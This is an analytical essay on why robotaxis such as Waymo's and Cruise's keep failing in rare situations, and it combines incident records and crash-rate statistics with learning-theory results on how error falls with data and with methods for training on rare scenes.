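The table lists more rare situations than common ones, but the common ones account for more incidents. School buses and closed lanes account for at least 48 known incidents, counting only the 24 school bus incidents in the Austin district and the 24 entries into closed lanes. The other situations account for a handful, apart from the power cut, which stopped many cars at once. Waymo's most frequent publicly known failures of the past year or so have therefore been mistakes in situations that any driver in those places would recognize.

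American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that the June recall was Waymo's sixth and mentions earlier ones over low-speed collisions with gates, chains and telephone poles. These are ordinary objects, and the fault was in how the cars perceived them or how much weight the software gave to avoiding them.

Recalls overrepresent common kinds of failure, though, because regulators and reporters notice a failure when it happens repeatedly. The flood recall, which cites a single incident, is an exception. A fleet could have thousands of kinds of failure that each happened once, were quietly corrected and never reached NHTSA.

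A log that nobody had filtered for repetition would be better evidence, and Austin keeps something closer to one. The city has recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and ignored police instructions (Texas Tribune, 2026). The log includes only problems that residents or officials noticed, but someone could sort its entries by the response the car should have made. The more often the same response recurred, the more the record would point to Koopman's fleet with 100 kinds of surprise rather than his fleet with 100,000.

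### How both records can be true

None of the 24 closed-lane entries caused a collision, and Waymo knew of no collision from the school bus fault. A crash rate therefore misses these failures, even though they expose construction workers and children to danger. Austin has a similar contrast between problems and crashes. Travis County, which includes the city, had 15,872 vehicle crashes in 2024, and the city recorded only two collisions that year that involved a self-driving car. Comparing those totals makes the cars look safer than it should, because they drove a tiny share of the county's miles, but the two collisions show how few of the 230 problems need to have been crashes.

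A good average can conceal even a failure that causes crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 99 in ordinary traffic and one in a closed construction lane. A fleet that has 13 in ordinary traffic and five in closed lanes over the same distance has 82% fewer crashes overall, but five times as many in closed lanes. Most human crashes come from a few familiar causes. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins says the cars reduce crashes that result from "human impairment, distraction, or error". A computer doesn't drink or look at a phone, so it can prevent many of these crashes without handling unusual situations any better than people do.

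Shared software also makes a machine's failures more conspicuous, because many cars can make the same mistake at once, while human drivers make different mistakes on different days. Seven Waymo cars made the same mistake at one set of closures on the same day, and thousands received the August 2025 release that made them pull away from school buses. Repairs spread just as quickly. Waymo corrected all 3,067 cars in 12 days, but no software update could correct the five human drivers who passed the Austin bus.

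Growth has a similar effect. If Waymo expands from 4,488 cars to the 20,000 it reportedly plans for the end of 2027, failures would appear in the news about four and a half times as often, even if the failure rate per mile stayed the same.

The low crash rate bears directly on the long-tail argument's practical conclusion that error never gets low enough. The rate includes crashes of every rare type the fleet has met, whether or not anyone has identified or fixed them, so it captures the harm the tail has done so far without a list of what is in it. On the roads where Waymo has driven, the total harm from injuries is well below the human level. This may not hold for freeways or for deaths.

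### What 271 million miles can show

Deaths are so rare that even this distance settles little. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. American drivers at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. A fleet can claim with 95% confidence to be at least as safe as people if it has no deaths over a distance at which a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

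$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required, which made the test look impractical in 2016. Waymo's present fleet could cover them in about three and a half months at the same pace. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles, nearly the required distance, but the calculation assumes no deaths in those miles, and people have died in crashes that involved its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle.

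Blaming the robotaxi for that death would be unreasonable, but the human rate also includes deaths in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong, so the same standard has to apply to both. If one death counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and if two count, to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark is also too lenient for a mainly urban service, because it is a national average that includes rural roads, which have more deaths per mile.

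Injury rates can be compared over far fewer miles than death rates. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without one. Waymo has had injuries, so its rate has to be compared with the human rate instead, and 271 million miles is plenty for that. Human drivers would be expected to have about 209 reported injuries over that distance, but only about three deaths. A large reduction in injuries is therefore well established if the benchmark is fair. A similar reduction in deaths is a reasonable guess from the injury figures, but it could be wrong if the car's rare mistakes are unusually deadly, such as driving at speed into a crew of workers.

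The mileage does limit how much harm can still be hidden, even though it could have missed any one rare kind of failure. A kind of failure that killed someone once every 500 million miles would have a 58% chance of not showing up in 271 million miles. Ten such kinds would together kill at nearly twice the human rate, and the chance that none of them had appeared would be about 0.4%.

All of this assumes that the fleet stays the same, but a software release can change how the cars drive, as the August 2025 release did around school buses. Miles driven on old software are therefore weaker evidence about the current version. They are even weaker evidence about freeway driving, where the cars met conditions absent from most of the 271 million miles.

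### One crash that ended a company's service

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had also published figures showing fewer collisions than human drivers. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her. The robotaxi then mistook the impact for a side collision, tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024.

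Unlike Waymo's encounters with school buses, this situation was rare. Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. By that estimate, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between about 5% and 39%.

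Cruise could have been unlucky, or its cars could have faced many kinds of rare disaster. If there had been 20 unrelated kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the chance of meeting at least one in 5 million miles would have been 63%. A single crash can't show which explanation is right, and Cruise didn't drive long enough to find out.

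## How fast error can fall, and whether it can reach zero

Cruise stopped too early for anyone to learn how its error rate would have changed with experience. Learning theorists have studied a general version of that question, in which a learner can collect unlimited examples. They treat whether its error tends to zero separately from how many examples it needs to reach a given error rate. The distinction matters because a learner whose error tends to zero can still need more examples than any fleet could collect to reach a particular rate.

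### A learner that always gets there

Until 1977, according to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), nobody knew whether a single method could approach the best possible error on every problem. The statistician Charles Stone then proved that a very simple one, the *k-nearest-neighbour* method, can. It classifies a new case by finding the $k$ most similar examples in its data and taking a majority vote of their labels. In Stone's proof, $k$ grows with the dataset, but more slowly. Each vote then includes more labels, which averages out noise, and the chosen examples also resemble the new case more closely, because a larger dataset contains better matches.

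The best possible error is the error of someone who knows all the true probabilities. It is above zero if the same input sometimes needs different answers. If the input always determines the answer, it is zero, and the method's error tends to zero as the training data grows. Stone's theorem covers every fixed distribution, however long its tail, so a long tail alone can't keep the error above some positive level.

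The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. Luc Devroye proved in 1982 that the error can fall arbitrarily slowly, and *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) cites a version from a 1996 textbook by Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi. For any learner and any sequence of numbers that falls to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which a perfect rule exists, but on which the learner's error is at least as high as the corresponding number in the sequence at infinitely many dataset sizes. So nobody can guarantee an error below 1% after a trillion examples without assuming something about the world.

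Berend and Kontorovich showed that the unseen share can shrink as slowly as one likes. Suppose each type has one of two labels, set by an independent fair coin flip. A learner can only guess on types it hasn't seen, so its error averages at least half the unseen share. If the unseen share falls slowly, so does every learner's average error.

### Exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow

Bousquet and colleagues studied how fast error falls when the learner knows in advance a set of candidate rules, one of which fits the world perfectly. They considered the rate on each fixed distribution and proved that, apart from trivial sets of rules, the best guaranteed rate can only be exponential, proportional to $1/n$ (which they call linear), or arbitrarily slow, so no set of rules has a best rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, for example.

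A car learning how deep a flood it can drive through illustrates the two faster rates. Each example gives a depth and whether the road was passable. If depths come only in whole centimetres, the car has nothing left to learn once it has seen the deepest passable depth and the shallowest impassable one. The chance that it hasn't yet seen both shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, $n$. If the depth can be any number, there is always a gap between the deepest passable example and the shallowest impassable one. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but the next flood can always fall inside it.

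If every type needs its own answer and there are infinitely many types, the problem falls into the arbitrarily slow class. Bousquet and colleagues note that this follows whenever a problem includes an endless list of cases for which any finite pattern of answers is possible. The birthdays of an endless supply of strangers are an example. With finitely many types, there are only finitely many possible rules, so the rate is exponential. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves the same three-way split for problems with more than two possible answers, as long as the number of answers is bounded.

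These classes describe what a learner can guarantee, and they can be misleading about what a company would experience. An arbitrarily slow problem may still be quick to learn on the distribution that a fleet happens to meet. An exponential rate can also take a very long time to have any effect. Suppose there are a million candidate rules, and every wrong one fails on at least one encounter in 1,000. The chance that some wrong rule still fits all the data is at most

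$$10^6 \times (1-0.001)^n,$$

which is 0.2% after 20,000 examples and less than one in 10 million after 30,000. But if the closest wrong rule fails only once in a billion encounters, the same 0.2% guarantee takes about 20 billion examples. The decline is exponential in both cases, but rare types decide when it begins.

### Why long tails produce power laws

Between these extremes, learning curves measured on neural networks usually follow a power law, with error proportional to $n^{-a}$. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) showed that a long tail is enough to produce one. Hutter's learner stores every labelled example, repeats the stored answer when a type appears again, and fails on anything new, so its expected error is exactly the average unseen share. Under Zipf's law with exponent $\beta$, this error falls as $n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$, the rate already derived for coverage.

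Each type's contribution to the error shrinks exponentially, but the total falls more slowly because the types drop out at different times. After $n$ examples, the learner has met nearly every type with probability well above $1/n$ and almost none with probability well below it. In an infinite Zipf tail, there are always rarer types left to meet, and each tenfold increase in data removes the same proportion of the remaining error, about 68% for $\beta = 2$ and 37% for $\beta = 1.25$. With a finite list, the rarer types eventually run out, and the error then falls exponentially.

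Hutter tested a learner that had to memorize each word in a single book. Over the first 1,000 words, its error fell roughly as $n^{-0.25}$. Later, the error fell faster than the power law predicted, because the sample contained a limited number of different words. An error curve that looks like a power law may therefore stop following one as the learner sees more data.

A power law does not always indicate a heavy tail. Hutter shows that even when frequencies shrink exponentially with rank, which is a very light tail, the error falls as $1/n$. The size of the exponent is more informative. Models with a fixed number of parameters usually have exponents of 1/2 or 1, depending on the error measure, whereas large neural networks have smaller ones. Hutter conjectures that explaining these smaller exponents requires data of unbounded complexity.

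His learner never generalizes, and he doesn't know whether the link between the two exponents holds in models that do. A network that inferred the right response to many unseen types would have a lower error than his learner, and its error might also fall at a different rate.

### Mobileye's argument about signal and noise

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), who work at the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, argue that neural networks can learn more slowly than Hutter's learner. In their view, seeing a rare case isn't enough, because the many common examples around it interfere with what the network learns.

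One study examines a small network trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, which adjusts the network's weights slightly after each example. Nine-tenths of the examples are common and ambiguous. Each has two equally good answers, and the data record one at random, as when a driver could safely pass an obstacle on either side. The remaining tenth is spread over many rare types, each with one correct answer, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law.

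Consider a weight that has to move in a particular direction for the network to learn a rare type of frequency $p$. After $T$ examples, that type has appeared about $pT$ times and has pushed the weight the right way each time, so the signal is proportional to $pT$. The ambiguous examples push the weight up and down at random. Random pushes mostly cancel, as 10,000 coin flips typically leave a difference of only about 100 between heads and tails, so the noise grows as $\sqrt{T}$. If the network's input has $d$ dimensions, only a small part of each push falls on this weight, which reduces the noise to about $\sqrt{T/d}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

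$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}.$$

The network learns the type once this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

For a type that makes up one encounter in 100,000, Hutter's learner needs about 100,000 examples. With $d = 1{,}000$, Mobileye's network needs about 10 million, including about 100 of that type.

After $T$ examples, the network has still not learned the types whose frequency is below about $1/\sqrt{dT}$. Under Zipf's law, the types rarer than $p$ have a total probability proportional to $p^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$. Substituting the boundary gives

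$$\text{error} \;\propto\; (dT)^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}.$$

The square root in the boundary halves the exponent that coverage alone would give. This squares the factor by which the data must grow for a given improvement, so an improvement that would have taken 10 times as much data takes 100 times as much.

| Zipf exponent β | Error exponent, coverage alone | Extra data for a hundredfold cut | Error exponent, Mobileye's network | Extra data for a hundredfold cut |
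|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 10,000 times | 0.25 | 100 million times |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 10 billion times | 0.1 | 10<sup>20</sup> times |

The error still tends to zero, because the signal grows in proportion to $T$ and the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's result concerns how fast the error falls, and it does not support the claim that the error can never vanish.

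The phrase "fundamental information-theoretic limits" overstates the obstacle. In the paper's own example, each rare type has a single fixed answer, so seeing a type once gives a learner everything it needs to know about it. Hutter's learner would store that answer and get the faster rate on the same rare types. The limit therefore comes from the training method, and a different method could avoid it.

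The noise might also fade during training. In the ideal network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the units that handle rare types stay switched off when a common example arrives, so they receive no push from it. Their analysis assumes that the random pushes continue for all $T$ steps. If the units separated early, rare types would be much easier to learn from then on. They don't report an experiment that tests whether this happens, and they only conjecture that deeper networks do worse than their small one.

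They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since the essay ends by directing readers to Meteor, Mobileye's own tool for finding and training on rare scenes. The algebra is correct, but the figures they use to show how bad the problem is deserve checking.

### Checking the figure of 10<sup>20</sup>

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that cutting an error from one in 100 to one in 10,000 takes $10^{20}$ times more data. In a companion essay, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they say a ten-thousandfold cut takes about $10^{40}$ times more. Both figures assume that error falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, so a hundredfold cut takes $100^{1/0.1} = 10^{20}$ times more data. They attribute an exponent this small to the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind derived in 2022 from more than 400 language models.

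The Chinchilla law has a different form. It predicts a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the number of its parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes):

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The original fit had $E = 1.69$ and a data exponent $b$ of 0.285. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They refitted the law to data reconstructed from a published chart and got $E = 1.82$ and $b = 0.366$. The table shows how much more data each exponent requires to cut the data term, $B/D^b$.

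| Source of the exponent | Data exponent | Hundredfold cut | Ten-thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 0.1 | 10<sup>20</sup> times | 10<sup>40</sup> times |
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.285 | 10 million times | 10<sup>14</sup> times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 290,000 times | 86 billion times |

The essay's figure for a hundredfold cut is about ten trillion times too high under the original fit. The error likely comes from not subtracting the constant $E$, which is 1.69. Under that fit, a model of unlimited size would have a total loss of 1.995 after training on 100 billion tokens and 1.850 after training on a trillion. The total loss falls by only 7% for a tenfold increase in data, which looks like a power law with an exponent of about 0.03. But the total loss doesn't follow a power law, because it can never go below $E$, so no amount of data could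 cut it by a hundredfold or even by half.

The correction also weakens their main empirical support. Their formula gives exactly 0.1 when $\beta = 1.25$, which they take to match the measured exponents. To give 0.285 or 0.366, it would need a $\beta$ of about 2.3 or 3.7, which means a much lighter tail. These exponents are also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give 0.366 a standard error of about 0.02, and raising or lowering the exponent by that much changes the 290,000 to about 150,000 or 600,000. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms, for a related exponent, that the original paper's range of uncertainty was more than forty times too narrow.

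Even the corrected figures support the practical advice in the essays. A company with a year of driving data can't collect 290,000 years' worth, so more of the same data won't deliver a hundredfold improvement at these rates. But the exponents come from models that predict text, and a car's failure rate could behave quite differently. To find the exponent for driving, researchers would have to train driving models on increasing amounts of data and count their failures on rare scenes.

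### Faster progress on the average

The exponents also describe what happens when developers add data and change nothing else, which developers rarely do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text from OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The measure is *log-perplexity*, the average over all tokens in the test of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the probability for "chocolate" is the one the model gave it after the first three words. Lower values mean better predictions.

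overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

An analysis of the record by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), and Anthropic's models show a less distinct speed-up.

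Some of the change may be a one-time recovery. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, adds that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The post nonetheless doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact.

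The speed-up shows that an exponent measured for one method poorly predicts how long an improvement will take, because better methods can replace years of data collection. It doesn't provide a new exponent, since METR plotted the loss against the date rather than the amount of data.

A lower average loss also need not mean fewer rare failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road and facing oncoming traffic. If the scene has probability $p$, a system that gets it wrong every time adds only about $p$ to its average loss, so training does little to correct the mistake.

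A rare failure can have very little effect on OpenAI's measure, the average loss per token. Suppose one token in a million belongs to a situation in which the model gives the correct token a probability of one in 1,000. Each such token has a loss of 6.9, so correcting the problem completely would lower the average by 0.0000069. At the 2026 rate, ordinary progress on common text lowers the average by the same amount in about 23 minutes. The average could therefore improve for years while this failure remained unchanged.

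The average loss can also miss improvements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast among models with downloadable weights as at the frontier. Later training could reduce rare failures without changing the loss, so finding out whether it does requires testing the rare cases directly.

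### What can keep error above zero

The constant $E$ in the Chinchilla law exists largely because the words so far don't determine the next word. Someone who writes "I really like" might continue with "chocolate" or "swimming", and even a perfect model could only give each its correct probability. Hutter shows that noisy labels add a similar floor to a learning curve, and one should subtract that floor before looking for a power law.

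Whether such ambiguity causes failures depends on what the system has to do. If a driver can safely pass an obstacle on either side, a model that predicts the driver's choice will always have some loss, but a car that picks either side will not fail. Ambiguity is dangerous when identical inputs require different actions. Suppose a parked van hides the pavement, and in one case out of 10,000 a child runs out from behind it. The camera images before that moment are the same whether or not the child is there. If the car drives past at full speed, it will hit a child once in 10,000 passes, however much data it has trained on. Slowing down near every parked van, or getting a warning from another car that can see behind it, would lower that rate.

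A world that keeps producing new types can also keep the error above zero. Stone's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a fixed distribution. A simple model shows how high the floor is. Suppose that there are $K$ equally common types, that each day $g$ of them disappear and $g$ new ones replace them, and that a fleet logs $m$ encounters a day. Every car fails on a new type until engineers have released a repair, which takes $L$ days from the first failure. The fleet meets each type $m/K$ times a day, so it waits about $K/m$ days for a new type to appear and another $L$ days for the repair. At any time there are about $g(K/m + L)$ unrepaired types, and dividing by $K$ gives their share of encounters:

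$$\text{error floor} \approx \frac{g}{m} + \frac{gL}{K}.$$

Suppose there are 100,000 types of situation, one new type appears each day, and a fleet has a million encounters a day and takes two weeks to make each repair. After a century of driving, the first term is one in a million and the second is 140 in a million, so the fleet would still fail about once in 7,100 encounters. That is nearly five times the failure rate allowed under the 99.997% requirement that Russell Ong of iMerit attributed to carmakers.

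A fleet ten times as large would lower only the first term, which is already negligible. Repairing failures within a day would lower the floor to 11 in a million, comfortably within Ong's limit. If the car already responded correctly to nine new types in ten, because they called for a familiar response, $g$ and the floor would both fall by a factor of ten. In a changing world, the error depends much more on the speed of repair and on generalization than on the number of miles driven. A real tail would complicate the model because rarer types take longer to appear, but each also causes fewer failures before it is repaired.

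The floor is above zero only while new types keep arriving. If the world changed more and more slowly, $g$ would shrink and the error could tend to zero.

### More failures at a lower rate

Even if the world doesn't change, the number of failures can grow while the failure rate falls, because people use a successful system more. Suppose the failure rate is proportional to $n^{-a}$, where $n$ is the fleet's total experience, and daily encounters are proportional to $n$. Daily failures are then proportional to $n \times n^{-a} = n^{1-a}$, which grows with $n$ whenever $a$ is below 1.

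| Error exponent $a$ | Failure rate after one doubling of use | Daily failures after one doubling | Failure rate after ten doublings | Daily failures after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down 50% | Unchanged | 1,024 times lower | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | Down 29% | Up 41% | 32 times lower | 32 times higher |
| 0.2 | Down 13% | Up 74% | 4 times lower | 256 times higher |
| 0.1 | Down 7% | Up 87% | 2 times lower | 512 times higher |

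A passenger should care about the failure rate, because it determines the risk of a trip. A regulator or a hospital has to deal with the number of failures. With $a = 0.2$, ten doublings would cut a passenger's risk to a quarter, but the city would see 256 times as many failures a day. The city would still be better off if the cars replaced human drivers who failed more often, though counting only the robotaxis' failures would not show this.

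An error rate averaged over a fleet's whole history also overstates the current rate. By Hutter's formulas, when coverage alone determines the error, the lifetime average is about $\beta$ times the current rate. With $\beta = 2$, the current error rate is about half the lifetime average.

For a failure so severe that one would be too many, the total over all time matters more than the rate or the daily count. If the error falls as $n^{-a}$ with $a$ at or below 1, the expected total grows without limit, even though the rate tends to zero. If one failure is enough to fix each type and there are $K$ types, the total can't exceed $K$.

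Bousquet and colleagues prove that the problems with an exponential rate are exactly those in which some learner makes only a finite number of mistakes on any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. It may be impossible to state a limit on that number in advance. Suppose a car measures flood depth in whole centimetres and treats a flood as passable if it is shallower than every impassable flood the car has met. The car will eventually stop misjudging floods, but the number of mistakes it makes before then depends on the depth of the first impassable flood it meets.

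## Ways of working safely with an unfinished tail

A self-driving car has to carry passengers during the years when it still misjudges some floods. Developers can limit the harm by deliberately training it on rare cases, keeping it away from conditions it handles badly, having it stop when a case looks unfamiliar, or letting a person decide.

### Making rare cases common in training

Premise 2, that finite experience leaves many types unseen, assumes that cases reach the system at their natural frequencies. Developers can change those frequencies by finding or creating rare scenes and training on far more of them than ordinary driving would provide.

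The "curse of rarity" described by Liu and Feng gives a reason to do this even when the data already contain the rare scenes. A network learns from the average push that a batch of examples gives its weights. Suppose ordinary scenes push the weights in directions that cancel out on average, and only a fraction $p$ of scenes, the safety-critical ones, push them consistently. Deleting the ordinary scenes' pushes leaves the average unchanged and removes their noise:

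$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all scenes}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical scenes only}).$$

If one scene in a million is critical, the ordinary scenes multiply the variance of the estimate by at least a million, and offsetting that with more of the same driving would take at least a million times as much data. Liu and Feng say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity in powers of ten, so the variance is inversely proportional to $p$. They also assume that ordinary scenes change the network's weights about as much as critical ones, which they expect to be roughly true at the start of training. Once a network handles ordinary scenes well, those scenes may change the weights less, and less extra data would be needed.

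Companies look for critical scenes in their fleets' recordings. Tesla has proposed a "shadow mode" that compares what a human driver does with what the software would have done, and uses the differences to pick out rare events. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports that the company receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. An AI model describes each clip in about 120 words and scores its rarity, so engineers can search for something like "feet hidden by car hood" at night.

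Crashes alone make poor training data. Liu and Feng point out that a network also needs near misses, in which the car avoided a crash, to learn what works. Standard data-rebalancing methods can handle common examples outnumbering rare ones by up to about 1,000 to one, but critical driving scenes can be outnumbered by more than a million to one.

### Teaching simulated traffic to cause crashes

Simulation can produce critical scenes on demand, but someone has to define "critical". *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether the car is right to do so depends on whom it endangers. The paper therefore uses a continuous measure, such as the shortest time to collision during a drive, instead of judging the car right or wrong. It then estimates how often that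 measure falls below a safety threshold in normal traffic.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated drivers around a test car by trial and error, rewarding them for making it crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck at the start because almost nothing that happens in traffic affects whether there is a crash. Their "dense" version deletes the uneventful moments and joins the critical ones, which in one experiment removed 99.3% of time steps. In one crash it found, a car cut in and made the test car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and caused a collision. Removing the 28 uneventful steps in between let the learner connect the two moves.

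To estimate a real crash rate, the method has most vehicles drive normally while a selected one occasionally makes a hostile move. Importance sampling then corrects for this, weighting each crash by how likely the same moves would have been in natural traffic. On a simulated two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one test in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million for natural traffic, so each crash received an average weight of about 1/20,000. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The method also worked with a real car surrounded by virtual vehicles on a highway test track, where it needed 156 runs instead of the roughly 25 million that natural traffic would have required.

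This is strong evidence that engineers can measure a known kind of danger thousands of times faster than by ordinary driving. But the estimate depends on the model of natural traffic behind it. If that model gives extreme manoeuvres too little probability, as the bell curves tested by Chen and colleagues did, the estimated crash rate will be wrong. Feng and colleagues also mainly varied other vehicles and the shape of the road, which are two of the six layers that one standard scheme uses to describe a driving scene. The other four are road signs and rules, temporary changes, weather and digital information, so the tests would not have revealed Waymo's trouble with floods and closed lanes.

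### Training on the worst scenario

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a training objective, called *scenario boosting*, that concentrates on whatever the system currently does worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $s$ is a scenario described in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and $G(s)$ is a source of many variations of that scenario. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the network's answer $f_\theta(x)$ is. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all training examples, while scenario boosting finds the scenario with the highest average loss and trains on it.

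Suppose a model gets 1% of ordinary scenes wrong and always fails on a fallen motorcyclist, who appears in one scene in ten million. In the overall average, the ordinary errors outweigh the motorcyclist errors by 100,000 to one. Scenario boosting instead compares the model's 100% error rate on the motorcyclist with its 1% error rate on ordinary scenes, so training focuses on the motorcyclist until another scenario has the highest error rate.

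An older technique, boosting, concentrates on the worst individual examples, so a single mislabelled photograph can badly distort its results. Averaging over many variations of a scenario avoids this, because one bad label barely changes the average.

Mobileye's tool Meteor is meant to supply the scenarios. It examines a failure and proposes a cause, such as the network missing people whose heads or legs are hidden. It then searches the recordings for similar scenes and checks whether the network does significantly worse than usual on them. If so, the scenes become training data, and a second tool, Genario, generates more of them with different weather, lighting and positions.

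This approach targets premise 4, that fixing failures one at a time removes too little of the tail. Each repair is supposed to cover a whole class, and software does the searching. Mobileye has published no measured results for it. The best independent support is *ReactBench-AD*, where a model that had learned to brake for inserted people and cars also braked for animals. But Koopman warns that retraining sometimes doesn't fix a bad behaviour, and speculates that systems learned as a single network are especially hard to correct.

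The objective ignores how often a scenario occurs, so one that comes up once a century counts as much as one that comes up daily. It also covers only the scenarios in the set $\mathcal{S}$, and nobody has a complete list of scenarios. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the AI agent can *name*, and Mobileye deliberately sets aside "black swan" events, which are unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. Their claim that the tail "is enumerable once you have the right semantic tools" therefore needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that a deployed system has a short catalogue of failures.

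Meteor also starts from failures in data Mobileye has already collected, so a type of failure with no recorded example can't trigger a search. Its finds include an aeroplane on a road. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters, and he lists local customs a car has to handle, such as people in some cities putting out chairs to reserve parking spaces. A person or a program has to come up with such a scene, or encounter it, before anyone can train on it.

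### Keeping the car out of hard places

A company can also shorten the tail by not driving in some places or conditions. This weakens premise 1, since types of situation that occur only outside the operating domain no longer count. It works immediately, for every car, even if nobody yet understands why the cars fail.

Waymo withdrew from freeways in November 2026 after California banned its cars from them, but it kept offering rides on ordinary streets. This keeps its cars out of closed freeway lanes. To return to freeways in California, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

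Restricting where the car drives lowers its overall failure rate less than it may seem, because the rate is averaged over only the driving that remains. Suppose freeways provide 30% of the imaginary car's encounters and 4,000 of its 10,000 rare types, so that 4 of every 100 encounters are with rare freeway types. If the car stays off freeways, 6 of every 70 encounters are still with rare types, or 8.6% instead of 10%. The larger gain is that the car has 40% fewer rare types left to learn, and it meets each of them 1.4 times as often per encounter.

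A domain limit also delays learning. Driverless cars that stay off freeways collect no driverless experience there, so Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, as Potter reports. Holt (2026) reported on July 29, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, that freeway rides were only starting to return after the pause in May. By early November, Waymo's cars were driving into closed lanes again.

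Weather is harder to exclude than freeways, because bad weather can reach a car wherever it is driving. In April 2026 Waymo began steering its cars away from fast roads likely to flood. In May it paused service in Atlanta after flash floods held up several cars, one of which needed recovery, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The April limits may not have covered the Atlanta streets, but the episode shows that a company has to predict which roads will fall outside its operating domain as the weather changes.

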